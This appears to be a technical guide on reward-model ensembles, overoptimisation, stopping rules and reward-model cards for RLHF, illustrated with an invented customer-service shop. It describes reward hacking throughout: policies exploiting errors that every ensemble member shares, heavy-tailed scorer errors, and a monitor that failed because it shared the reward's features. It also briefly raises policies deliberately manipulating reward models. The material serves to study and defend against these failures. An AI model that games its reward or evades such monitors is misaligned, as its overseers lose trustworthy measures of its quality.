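The remedy is to subtract from each member's scores its average score on the same reference answers to the same prompt. If the first member's average is 0.5 and the second's is 3.5, both now score A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, and the spread is zero. The shop can use the 16 replies per prompt that it already samples from the reference policy as the reference answers.

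If one member of a two-member ensemble scores every reply higher than the other does, by 3 points on average, their scores need to be centred before they are combined. Otherwise the minimum is always the lower-scoring member's score, and the other member has no effect. A variance penalty is also distorted. If the members' raw scores differ by 4 points on one reply and 2 points on another, the variances are 4 and 1, so the penalty favours the second reply. After centring, the members differ by 1 point on each reply, and both variances are 0.25, so the penalty treats the replies equally.

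Subtracting each member's overall average score doesn't remove offsets that vary by prompt type. If one member scores greetings 2 points too high and refund disputes 2 points too low, and another does the reverse, their overall averages can match while they differ by 4 points on every greeting. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) includes a separate term for such offsets in its formula for expected disagreement.

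Eisenstein and colleagues reduced the offsets between members by adding a small multiple of $(r(x,y_c)+r(x,y_r))^2$ to the training loss. The term is zero when the two scores lie equally far above and below zero, and unlike a penalty on each squared score, it doesn't shrink the gap between them. It encourages a common zero point but doesn't guarantee one, so a team should still check the offsets on new prompts. Centring doesn't change the scale of the scores, so each member still needs its own temperature.

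### Combination rules

With $k$ members and centred scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$, the common rules are

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \bar r = \frac1k\sum_i r_i, \qquad R_{\min} = \min_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2.$$

Suppose five members give an ordinary reply 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and a strange one −0.5, 0.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0:

| Rule | Ordinary reply | Strange reply |
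|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | −0.50 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 1.00 | 0.65 |

If one reward model in an ensemble scores a strange reply far higher than the others do, the mean score can be highest for that reply. Subtracting λ times the variance from the mean penalises this disagreement and can put another reply first. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so λ has to be halved to keep the same balance. A model card should therefore give λ together with the unit of the scores.

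The three rules are closely related. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single score with a distribution of possible rewards and derives one effective reward from it. One of its two derivations uses robust optimisation, which plans for an unfavourable distribution close to the model's own. Applied to an ensemble, the standard formula for this is

$$R_\eta = -\frac1\eta\,\ln\!\Big(\frac1k\sum_i e^{-\eta r_i}\Big).$$

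This approaches the mean as η approaches zero and the minimum as η grows. For small η it is roughly the mean minus η/2 times the variance, so choosing a rule mostly means choosing how cautious to be. Setting η = 1 corresponds to λ = 0.5 and gives the strange reply 0.68, close to the 0.65 in the table.

### The 2023 experiments

The case for ensembles began with Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Because human labels were too expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 7 billion parameters to label the training comparisons and later to judge the policy's answers. They trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models that differed only in fine-tuning seed. In half of the study, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

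The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models raised the final score from the large model by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with flipped ones. Using the ensemble's minimum score or penalising variance showed no overoptimisation, but using the mean did when labels were flipped. Under PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) prevented it. A single reward model needed β = 0.2 to prevent it, which lowered the policy's quality. Ensembles of four or five reward models were large enough.

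The percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on the zero point of the large model's scores, but the win rates are clearer. With flipped labels, the answers selected by the small ensembles beat those selected by single reward models about 58% of the time under all three rules. For ensembles whose members had 1.3 billion parameters, the figure was 72% with the mean and 74% with the variance penalty.

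The experiment's setup also favoured ensembles. The same model wrote the labels and judged the policy, so the members could not learn any labeller bias that the judge didn't also reward. Averaging can reduce the error from randomly flipped labels. But real labellers might all overrate long answers, and averaging would not remove that bias because every member would learn it.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion. With their largest reward models, summaries chosen by best-of-n beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time using a single reward model, 87.3% using an ensemble of fine-tuning seeds, and 90% using an ensemble of pretraining seeds. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it could share the ensemble members' errors. Ensembles also scored better with a separate language-model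 judge, but its ratings showed more reward hacking under reinforcement learning.

The combination rule mattered little in these tests, and the mean was usually at or near the top. The cautious rules did slightly better only on summaries with the smaller reward models, which may explain why they helped Coste and colleagues, who mostly used even smaller models. In a newer test, Afrin and Shihab also found no rule clearly better than the mean at selecting correct answers. They combined five judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. The mean selected a correct answer on 10% of problems and the other rules on 7.5% to 10.8%, with all differences within the margin of error. Combining five judges beat the average single judge by 2.8 points. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of problems, so the test could easily have missed a modest difference between rules.

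### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues found several habits that all members of an ensemble rewarded. Policies trained for helpfulness began to answer in lists. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists, but the share rose to roughly 50% when policies were trained against the ensemble or against three of its five members individually. Summaries became twice as long and copied more from the source. When the reward was instead for factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid mistakes.

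The proposed explanation is that the spread of an ensemble's scores is informative near the boundary between good and bad answers in the training data, but too small far from it. Training can move the policy into regions where every member extrapolates in the same wrong direction.

The mathematics shows why a better measure of spread can't solve this. Write each member's error on an answer as $c+u_j$, where $c$ is common to all members and the $u_j$ are independent. Afrin and Shihab show that, for $J$ members,

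$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u),$$

where disagreement is the variance between the members' aligned scores. The common error is missing from the formula for disagreement. Compare two invented ensembles of five:

| | Var(c) | Var(u) | Disagreement | Error variance of the mean |
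|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble P | 0 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Ensemble Q | 1 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.01 |

Q has a tenth of P's disagreement but ten times P's error variance. In the earlier example of 16 equally good replies, the highest score would overstate quality by about 0.6 points under P and 1.8 under Q.

The scores alone cannot distinguish an error shared by every ensemble member from real quality. If every member of the shop's ensemble overrates replies that offer forbidden refunds by one point, the scores are the same as if those replies really were one point better. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a human check against the refund policy.

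Shared errors also limit what extra members can add. If the errors of any two members have correlation ρ, an ensemble of $J$ is worth

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent members. Afrin and Shihab estimated that four real judges were worth about 1.5. That implies an average correlation of 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. But they measured the errors against another learned judge, and random noise in that judge looks like an error shared by the whole ensemble. The true number could be higher.

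### Reporting the spread

The shop can report spread next to accuracy for each slice. To calculate the spread, it takes the standard deviation, across the five ensemble members, of the score gap between the better and the worse reply in each pair, then averages over pairs. If a member adds the same offset to both scores, the offset cancels in the gap and can't inflate the spread.

| Slice | Accuracy | Spread |
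|---|---|---|
| Same kinds of prompt, same policies | 80% | 0.3 |
| Warranty disputes | 77% | 0.5 |
| Answers from the policy about to be trained | 69% | 0.4 |
| Courteous replies that break refund rules | 58% | 0.2 |

The ensemble members disagree least on the slice where accuracy is worst, so they probably share an error about refund rules. They disagree more on warranty disputes, but the scorer is nearly as accurate there as on familiar prompts. High disagreement is a good reason to collect labels, but it doesn't prove that a score is wrong. According to Afrin and Shihab, Gleave and Irving found only a weak relation between this kind of uncertainty and actual error.

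*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, puts an interval around each answer's score and counts a prediction as confident if the two answers' intervals don't overlap. Suppose the shop's ensemble ranks 200 of 1,000 labelled pairs wrongly, and 60 of those predictions are confident. Those 60 pairs, 6% of the total, are errors that the ensemble's spread did not flag, and people should read them to look for a common cause.

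Low disagreement is even weaker evidence after a run in which disagreement reduced the reward. In Coste and colleagues' noisy PPO experiment, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only about 20% with a variance penalty. The penalty did improve results there. But it would also push a policy towards any answer that all members overrate, since such answers carry no penalty. A card should therefore state whether the spread affected the reward:

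| Entry | Invented shop |
|---|---|
| Members | Five |
| What differs | Fine-tuning seeds 17 to 21 |
| What they share | Base model, comparisons, rubric versions |
| Alignment | Centred on the same 16 reference replies per prompt, one temperature per member |
| Spread | Standard deviation of score gaps, for every slice |
| Reward | Score of the member with seed 17 |
| Effect of spread on the reward | None; the other four members only monitor |

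### Cheaper estimates

Many newer methods avoid training and running several full reward models. The simplest puts several small output layers, or heads, on one language model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that a model with three heads gave similar results to three full models under PPO. Another method gives each member its own LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies a shared model. An overview in *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles worked better against reward hacking than separate heads. Some teams average the weights of several reward models into one, which takes little compute to run but gives only one score, so there is no disagreement to report.

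*RewardUQ* tested separate heads, LoRA adapters, random dropout (switching off parts of the network at random and scoring again) and a Bayesian output layer that estimates its own uncertainty. The Bayesian layer did best in most settings, but separate heads beat it on one of the three training datasets. The choice of starting model had a larger effect than the choice of method. Heads and Bayesian layers sit on a frozen language model, and they improved a great deal when that model was already a trained reward model. The comparison didn't include reinforcement learning, so it can't show which estimate would stay reliable when a policy is trained against it. Members that share a frozen model are also likely to share its blind spots.

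Other proposals need only one model. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains a reward model to predict several quantiles of the reward, then uses the median as the score and the width of an interval as the uncertainty. It offers a guarantee on how often the interval contains the target, but such guarantees normally require new data to resemble the calibration data, which may not hold as training changes the policy's answers. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) can also estimate uncertainty by prompting a language model. A card should name the method used to estimate uncertainty, since a quantile interval and an ensemble's spread can differ widely on the same answer.

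### When an ensemble is worth its cost

Using an ensemble in the reward helps most when labels are few or noisy and the run is long, because the members' separate errors are then large and the policy has time to exploit them. It is a poor choice when the likely fault is in the rubric or the labels. For the shop's refund problem, five more reward models trained on the same comparisons would help less than a few hundred new labels.

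Few teams can afford to pretrain a modern language model five times to make an ensemble more diverse. Mixing existing base models is cheaper, but Malik and colleagues got better PPO results from reward models built from the policy's own lineage, so a mixed ensemble could make the reward worse.

Using the extra members only as monitors avoids most of the extra computation. If a run scores a million replies, using an ensemble of five as the reward takes five million scores. Training against one member and running the other four on 200 replies at each of 20 checkpoints adds only 16,000 scores to the original million. This loses the benefit of averaging, but the policy never trains against the other four members, so a growing gap between their scores and the reward is a useful warning. The gap won't reveal errors that all five members share.

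## Overoptimisation and when to stop

The extra members of the shop's ensemble can give a warning during a run, but the team has to decide beforehand what it will do about one. A card therefore needs a stopping rule, a condition written before the run under which optimisation ends or pauses. The rule guards against overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while quality by an independent measure falls. Two other problems can also produce a disappointing policy, and they need different repairs:

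| Problem | Sign | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to optimise | The score of the policy's answers hardly rises | Check the learning rate, the penalty and the spread of scores |
| Reward-model overfitting | Before policy training begins, loss falls on the training comparisons and rises on held-out ones | Train the reward model for less time or on more data |
| Overoptimisation | The score of the policy's answers rises and their independently measured quality falls | Stop the run, or collect labels on the new answers |

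A policy can overoptimise a reward model that shows no overfitting on held-out comparisons. Those comparisons usually come from the same policies as the training comparisons, while the optimisation run produces answers that none of those policies gave.

### Quality as a function of distance

The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels are too expensive for most teams to track quality through many runs, so the researchers replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used this "gold" model to score 100,000 pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised a policy against each proxy using best-of-n or PPO. They then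 scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

Typically the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's average gold score to zero. Two formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

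Gao and colleagues estimated α and β from the measurements. The coefficient α controls how fast quality rises at first, and β controls how soon the gains run out. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient, also written β, which was zero in most of their PPO runs.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start of a run, because its slope is infinite at $d=0$.

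Suppose the invented shop measures α = 1 and β = 0.3 for best-of-n. With the KL divergence taken as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, 16 replies give 2.77 − 0.94 ≈ 1.84 nats. Its square root, $d$, is about 1.35, so quality is 1.35 × (1 − 0.3 × 1.35) ≈ 0.80.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 0.77 |
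| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

The best $d$ is α/(2β), which corresponds to n ≈ 43. This n is hard to estimate precisely, since a β of 0.25 would move the peak to about 147 replies and a β of 0.35 to about 20. But the curve is flat near its peak, so a small error in n lowers quality only slightly. With 16 replies instead of 43, the shop loses 0.03 of quality and generates almost two thirds fewer replies.

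Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With the shop's two coefficients, the peak would be at a KL divergence of about 106 nats, compared with 2.8 for best-of-n, so coefficients fitted to one method can't be used for the other.

Stopping too late is worse than stopping too early by the same factor. In reinforcement learning, a run that stops at half the best distance keeps 85% of the possible gain, while one that stops at twice the best distance keeps 61%. For best-of-n, the figures are 75% and zero. The formulas give these percentages for any values of α and β, so a team unsure where the peak lies should choose the smaller budget.

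Optimisation can still be worth continuing when the score rises faster than quality. Suppose the reward model's errors are independent of quality and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Quality then rises half as fast as the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in quality seen in practice mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, where high scores no longer go with high quality. A stopping rule should therefore depend on measured quality, not on the gap between quality and score.

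In this experiment, as in Coste and colleagues' later tests of ensembles, one model both produced the labels and scored the results, so its mistakes counted as the truth. Gao and colleagues also warn that their formulas may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate a reward model. They didn't expect this from the GPT-3 models they used, but developers in 2026 can't rule it out so easily.

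Training without a separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing it in reinforcement learning also fits the GPT-4-judged win rates of DPO and related methods. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to the fixed set of answers these methods usually train on, because the pull towards the reference policy weakens as the new policy moves away from those answers.

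### More comparisons and a larger budget

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons improved results, but they had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model of the problem, they prove that the gain in true quality can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality among possible answers, $K$ is the KL budget, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The first term in the minimum limits how far the policy can move. The second limits how much the comparisons can reveal about which answers are good. Once $K$ exceeds the second term, a larger budget doesn't raise the ceiling, so Aouad and colleagues recommend a budget that grows with the logarithm of $pM$.

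The budget therefore grows slowly with the number of labels. Twice as many comparisons justify only 0.7 more nats, and ten times as many justify 2.3. The formula is less helpful for setting the first budget, because it depends on $p$, which nobody can look up for customer-service replies. With the shop's 30,000 comparisons, the second term is 11.0 nats if $p$ is 1 and 4.1 nats if $p$ is 0.001.

The theory also helps explain why quality falls. To show that a policy can come close to the ceiling, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal reward model, whose score is the expected quality of an answer given all the comparisons. A policy's expected quality then equals its expected score, so further optimisation is at worst wasted effort. Optimising against a trained reward model can lower quality because the model can give high scores to answers on which the comparisons provide hardly any evidence.

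In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons for proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Peak quality grew roughly as the square root of $\log M$. This curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation with clean labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones, though plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, from two to 1,000 with 300 comparisons each, so some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts. The fits describe the height of the peak rather than its location, so they support the advice on budgets only indirectly. Tests with human labels and actual policy training have yet to be done.

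### KL as a budget

Teams like KL budgets because measuring KL requires no labels and most training software already logs it. But KL counts every change in the policy, whether good, bad or irrelevant. Suppose the reference policy ends 5% of its replies with "Best wishes" and the trained policy ends all of them that way. If nothing else changes, the KL is ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats. Raising the share of replies that promise a forbidden refund from 1% to 10% gives a KL of only 0.14 nats.

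A KL budget set for one optimiser doesn't carry over to another. Gao and colleagues found that PPO used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimise it. Without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of PPO steps, whereas in best-of-n it grows with the logarithm of n. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL.

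Nor did a KL penalty raise quality at a given distance in that experiment. It made the run settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much like early stopping, although Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on the training settings. (Conservative ensembles can change the curve itself, but only for errors that their members don't share.)

Model size may matter too. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise posts without a KL penalty, in most runs with a bonus for varied output instead. KL grew steadily without an immediate collapse at 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, but similar amounts of KL came with severe overoptimisation at 2.8 billion.

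The middle-sized model, with 2.8 billion parameters, is the exception. Each setting ran with only one random seed, so chance may explain part of the pattern, but this model failed at all six strengths of the bonus. Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL, but they trained both against the same reward model. In the standard pipeline that Çağatan and Akgün describe, the reward model starts from the policy's own checkpoint, so their reward model probably changed along with the policy.

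Çağatan and Akgün also measured the KL between successive versions of the policy. It kept growing in the runs without a penalty, even in some that looked healthy early on. This growth could serve as a warning sign that takes little compute to track, but it would miss some failures, since the KL stayed bounded in runs with a weak KL penalty that eventually overoptimised.

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions using a hand-written reward for citations, legal jargon and length. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 0.500 to 0.333, while the logged KL rose from 0.0009 to only 0.007. A team relying on a KL budget of 0.01 would have missed the drop in accuracy.

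However, these KL values are probably per token, although the paper doesn't specify the unit. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of $K$ nats per answer can change the frequency of any kind of answer by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. If the two logged values were per answer, the checkpoints could differ from the starting policy by at most about 2 and 6 percentage points. Accuracy could then differ by at most 8 points between them, but it fell by 17. Sampling error could account for some of this gap, because with 84 questions the margin of error on the change is about ±15 points. But training software often averages KL over tokens, and for answers of 150 tokens, 0.007 per token comes to about 1.1 nats per answer, which is about the divergence best-of-n sampling reaches with seven answers.

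A card should therefore state whether its budget is per token or per answer. The legal run is still a good reason to check quality early, since accuracy had fallen before a tenth of the run was over. The final accuracy, 0.072 on a larger test, is harder to interpret. It was low mainly because only 11% of answers still included the required last line. The reward favoured long answers, and most hit the 256-token limit before reaching that line. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't yet tell whether the model learned to avoid committing to an answer or was cut off before it could give one.

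### Heavy-tailed errors

Even a small KL budget, correctly measured per answer, may not keep a policy away from answers with extreme errors. Suppose 1% of the replies from the shop's policy come to be of a kind that the reference policy produced once in a million. This adds about 0.08 nats to the KL divergence, which lowers the objective by 0.008 with a penalty of β = 0.1.

How much the change raises the mean score depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how common very large errors are. If the scorer's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the largest one in a million average about 5 points, and the mean score rises by 0.05. If the tail is heavy, so that the chance of an error above $t$ points is $1/t^2$, the largest one in a million start at 1,000 points, and the mean score rises by at least 10. In the heavy-tailed case, the policy gains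 a lot of reward with almost no increase in KL, and its replies may be no better than before.

According to Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) concluded that a KL penalty can't eliminate the errors that dominate at high rewards, especially when tails are heavy. Yano and colleagues add that heavy tails do no harm in best-of-n sampling if correct answers dominate the top of the distribution.

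It is hard to check a reward model for such a tail. Even if the shop scored 100,000 replies, it would have a 90% chance of missing the one-in-a-million kind. Bounding the score is a safer defence, because if rewards can only lie between 0 and 1, changing 1% of replies can add at most 0.01 to the mean.

### Early stopping for best-of-n

For best-of-n, Yano and colleagues offer a stopping rule that needs no labels. They study problems with checkable answers and assume that the scores of correct and incorrect answers each follow a normal distribution, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers have the higher mean but incorrect ones vary more, a larger sample helps at first. Eventually the highest score is likely to belong to an incorrect answer. The turning point is roughly

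$$n^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

With means of 1.5 and 0 and standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.5, $n^*$ is 90. This estimate is very sensitive to $\sigma_w$. Reducing $\sigma_w$ from 1.5 to 1.4 would raise $n^*$ to about 1,130, and increasing it to 1.6 would lower $n^*$ to 23.

In use, nobody knows which answers are correct, so the method waits for at least 32 scores, fits a mixture of two normal distributions to them, and treats the group with the higher mean as the correct answers. It stops sampling if scores vary more in the lower group than in the higher one and the number of samples has reached $n^*$. The researchers tested it on maths and programming problems with 10,000 stored answers each. Early stopping gave higher accuracy with far fewer samples where ordinary best-of-n got worse with more samples, but it didn't improve accuracy where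 more samples kept helping.

The rule relies on correct answers scoring higher on average. If the shop's scorer overrates forbidden refunds, the fit may put those replies in the "correct" group without any sign of the error. Customer-service replies also aren't always clearly right or wrong, and Yano and colleagues leave open-ended tasks to future work. The shop would do better to measure the quality of its selected replies at a few values of n and fix n in advance.

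### Independent evaluators

An independent evaluator is a measure of quality that plays no part in training the policy. That alone doesn't guarantee that its errors differ from the reward model's. The shop has several candidates:

| Evaluator | What it shares with the reward model | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Another reward model trained on the same comparisons | Labels and rubric | Any mistake in the labels |
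| The training labellers, judging new replies | People and rubric | Forbidden refunds, if these labellers like them |
| A language-model judge | Possibly the base model or much of its training text | Habits that many language models favour |
| Finance staff with the refund rules | Very little | Rudeness |
| Repeat complaints in a small live trial | Very little | Harm that customers don't notice |

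None of these is enough alone. The shop could use both the finance department's check and a comparison by people who supplied no training labels, because the two are unlikely to miss the same things.

Sahoo and Shenk describe a monitor that failed. They designed a score to detect answers that merely looked lawyerly, but they built it from citations, jargon and length, the same three features that the reward favoured. The score depended almost entirely on length and approached its maximum for nearly all answers, right or wrong, so it could no longer distinguish between them. They conclude that a monitor has to be structurally independent of the reward it monitors.

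Even a good evaluator becomes less reliable when a team repeatedly uses its results to make decisions. When the team keeps the checkpoint with the best score, that score exaggerates the checkpoint's quality, just as a benchmark score does when used to pick a reward model. If the errors are normally distributed, the expected exaggeration from choosing among $k$ equally good policies is at most the standard error times $\sqrt{2\ln k}$. With 200 fresh comparisons per policy, the standard error is 3.5 points, so the expected exaggeration is at most 8.7 points for 20 policies and 13 for 1,000.

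Larger samples reduce this kind of exaggeration, but they can't correct a bias in the evaluator. If the evaluator slightly prefers long replies and the team uses its results to choose checkpoints, adjust the penalty and restart runs, replies will tend to get longer. The evaluator has then become a slow reward signal, even though no algorithm trains on it. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) include a more general version of this in their hypothesis about reward hacking, in which policies and evaluators adapt to each other and settle on shared blind spots.

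Using fresh prompts for each check and counting all the checks helps reveal when repeated use has made them less reliable. The team should also reserve a final set of prompts and a separate group of judges for a single test of the finished policy. If the policy fails and the team resumes training because of the result, the team needs a new final test.

### The entry to write before the run

A complete entry covers the optimiser, the penalty, the budget, the independent evaluator, the checking interval, the trigger, the person who decides, and when the team will collect new labels. (This list is a proposal based on the evidence above, not an existing standard.) The invented shop might write:

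| Entry | Invented shop |
|---|---|
| Optimiser | PPO, with scores centred on the reference policy's 16 replies per prompt |
| Penalty | β = 0.1, in the score unit given on the card |
| Budget | 10 nats per answer |
| Independent evaluator | Customers who labelled no training data compare replies; finance staff check promises of refunds |
| Checks | After steps 5 and 10, then every 20 steps up to step 360 |
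| Sample | 200 fresh prompts per check |
| Quality trigger | The current policy wins 44% of comparisons or fewer at two checks in a row |
| Refund trigger | At least 3 of the 50 highest-scoring replies promise a forbidden refund |
| Decision | The run pauses automatically; the head of customer service decides whether it resumes and records why |
| New labels | After a pause for quality or refunds, 2,000 comparisons of the current policy's replies |
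| Final test | 500 unused prompts, once |

The first two checks come early because of the legal run. Later checks can be evenly spaced. If KL grows with the square of the number of steps, $d$ grows in proportion to the number of steps, so checks a fixed number of steps apart are also evenly spaced along the curve.

The shop compares the current policy with the version from five checks earlier, or with the reference policy if there have been fewer than five checks. If it used the checkpoint just before the current one, it could miss a slow decline because each drop in quality would be tiny. Always using the reference policy could hide a large fall from peak quality, since the current policy might still beat the reference.

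The trigger requires two bad results in a row because single results are noisy. If quality has levelled off and the true win rate is 50%, a single check has about a 5% chance of showing 44% or less. Over 20 checks, a rule that required only one bad result would stop the run needlessly 64% of the time, while requiring two in a row reduces this to about 5%. If the true win rate drops to 40%, the next two checks will trigger a stop about 79% of the time. If it drops only to 45%, they will do so about 17% of the time. The rule often misses small declines at first, which is tolerable because later checks can catch them if they continue.

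The 20 checks take 4,000 human comparisons in total, a sizeable number next to the 30,000 in the training data. A smaller team could check half as often, but it would go further past the peak before noticing. It can also save work by using replies from the same samples for its calibration checks during training.

A stopping rule fixed before the run can be wrong, and the team will learn things during the run that it couldn't have known earlier, so the rule should trigger a pause rather than a permanent stop. Someone whose project doesn't depend on finishing the run should decide whether to resume. A written reason for each override lets later readers judge whether the rule constrained the team.

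### New labels

After a pause for quality, the shop can go back to an earlier checkpoint or collect labels on the replies that the policy now gives and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of new labels from their formula. If a run covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage, final quality is

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

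With α = 1, β = 0.3 and $d$ = 10, one stage gives 3.1 and two stages give 5.2. The calculation assumes that the coefficients stay the same for every new reward model and that the distances add up. It can't hold for very large $k$, because predicted quality would grow without limit, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. Still, the calculation shows why fresh labels help most in long runs, where the policy would otherwise go furthest from the reward model's data.

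New labels can't fix a bad rubric. If the refund trigger caused the pause, the shop should first check whether its labellers preferred the forbidden promises. If they did, 2,000 more labels under the same instructions would only reinforce the error, so the shop needs to change the rubric before collecting more labels.

The retrained reward model also needs a new version of the card. Its scores may have a different zero point and unit, so the old β and calibration figures may no longer apply. The team can add the evaluator's comparisons to the new training data, but it then needs different judges for the next stage, because the old ones would no longer be an independent check on a reward model trained on their comparisons.

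## Published cards and a completed example

Some developers already publish cards for their reward models. Comparing a few of these with the entries proposed so far shows which facts developers already record.

### Five reward models

NVIDIA's *Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward-Principle* (2025) describes a model that scores how well a reply meets a principle the user chooses, such as correctness. The Skywork-Reward-V2 card, by Liu and colleagues at Skywork, covers eight reward models. The Allen Institute for AI's *Model Card for Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2* (2025) covers six versions of a reward model released with RewardBench 2. The institute's *OLMo-2-1124-7B-RM* belongs to a family of open language models. The fifth, cleanrl's *EleutherAI_pythia-1b-deduped__reward__tldr*, comes from an open-source reinforcement-learning project. Its page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, read "No model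 card".

Five hand-picked examples can't show how common any gap is. Cards change, so the table gives the date of each copy. "Not on card" means the card omits a fact, although a linked paper may include it.

| Field | Nemotron | Skywork | RewardBench 2 model | OLMo 2 | CleanRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of copy | 15 April 2026 | 4 January 2026 (mirror site) | 12 December 2025 (mirror site) | 28 July 2026 | 21 November 2024 |
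| Starting model | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Listed for all eight | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B-1124-SFT | Only in the model's name |
| Training data | HelpSteer3, 77,564 items | 26 million pairs, sources not on card | "Combined", explained in linked paper | Not on card | Absent |
| Labellers | People, no details | People and language models, no details | Not on card | Not on card | Absent |
| Loss | Linked paper | Bradley–Terry | Not on card | Not on card | Absent |
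| Longest training input | About 4,000 tokens | 16,384 tokens | Not on card | Not on card | Absent |
| Meaning of a score | Formula in example code | One worked example | Not on card | Not on card | Absent |
| The reward model's own results | By subject and difficulty | Totals on seven benchmarks | Six domains for each version | Not on card | Absent |

None of the five cards includes a rubric, the treatment of ties, calibration, ensemble disagreement or a stopping rule. (The RewardBench 2 card has a column called "Ties", but it reports results on the benchmark's Ties domain.) The missing stopping rules are understandable, because a publisher can't know which policies other people will train, but the other gaps concern the reward model itself.

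The meaning of a score varies widely between these cards. Nemotron's example code subtracts the model's raw output for "No" from its raw output for "Yes", so the score is the log odds of "Yes" over "No". A score of zero means the model gives both answers equal probability, and the example score of 4.875 makes "Yes" about 131 times as likely as "No". These odds are accurate only if the model is well calibrated, but zero has the same definition for every prompt. NVIDIA's *Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward*, a related scorer, has no defined zero point, and its card warns against comparing scores across prompts.

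Both NVIDIA cards list HelpSteer3 as the training data, but the name alone doesn't show which part of the dataset each model was trained on. The related scorer was trained on 30,799 pairs with human preferences, while the principle scorer was trained on replies with written comments.

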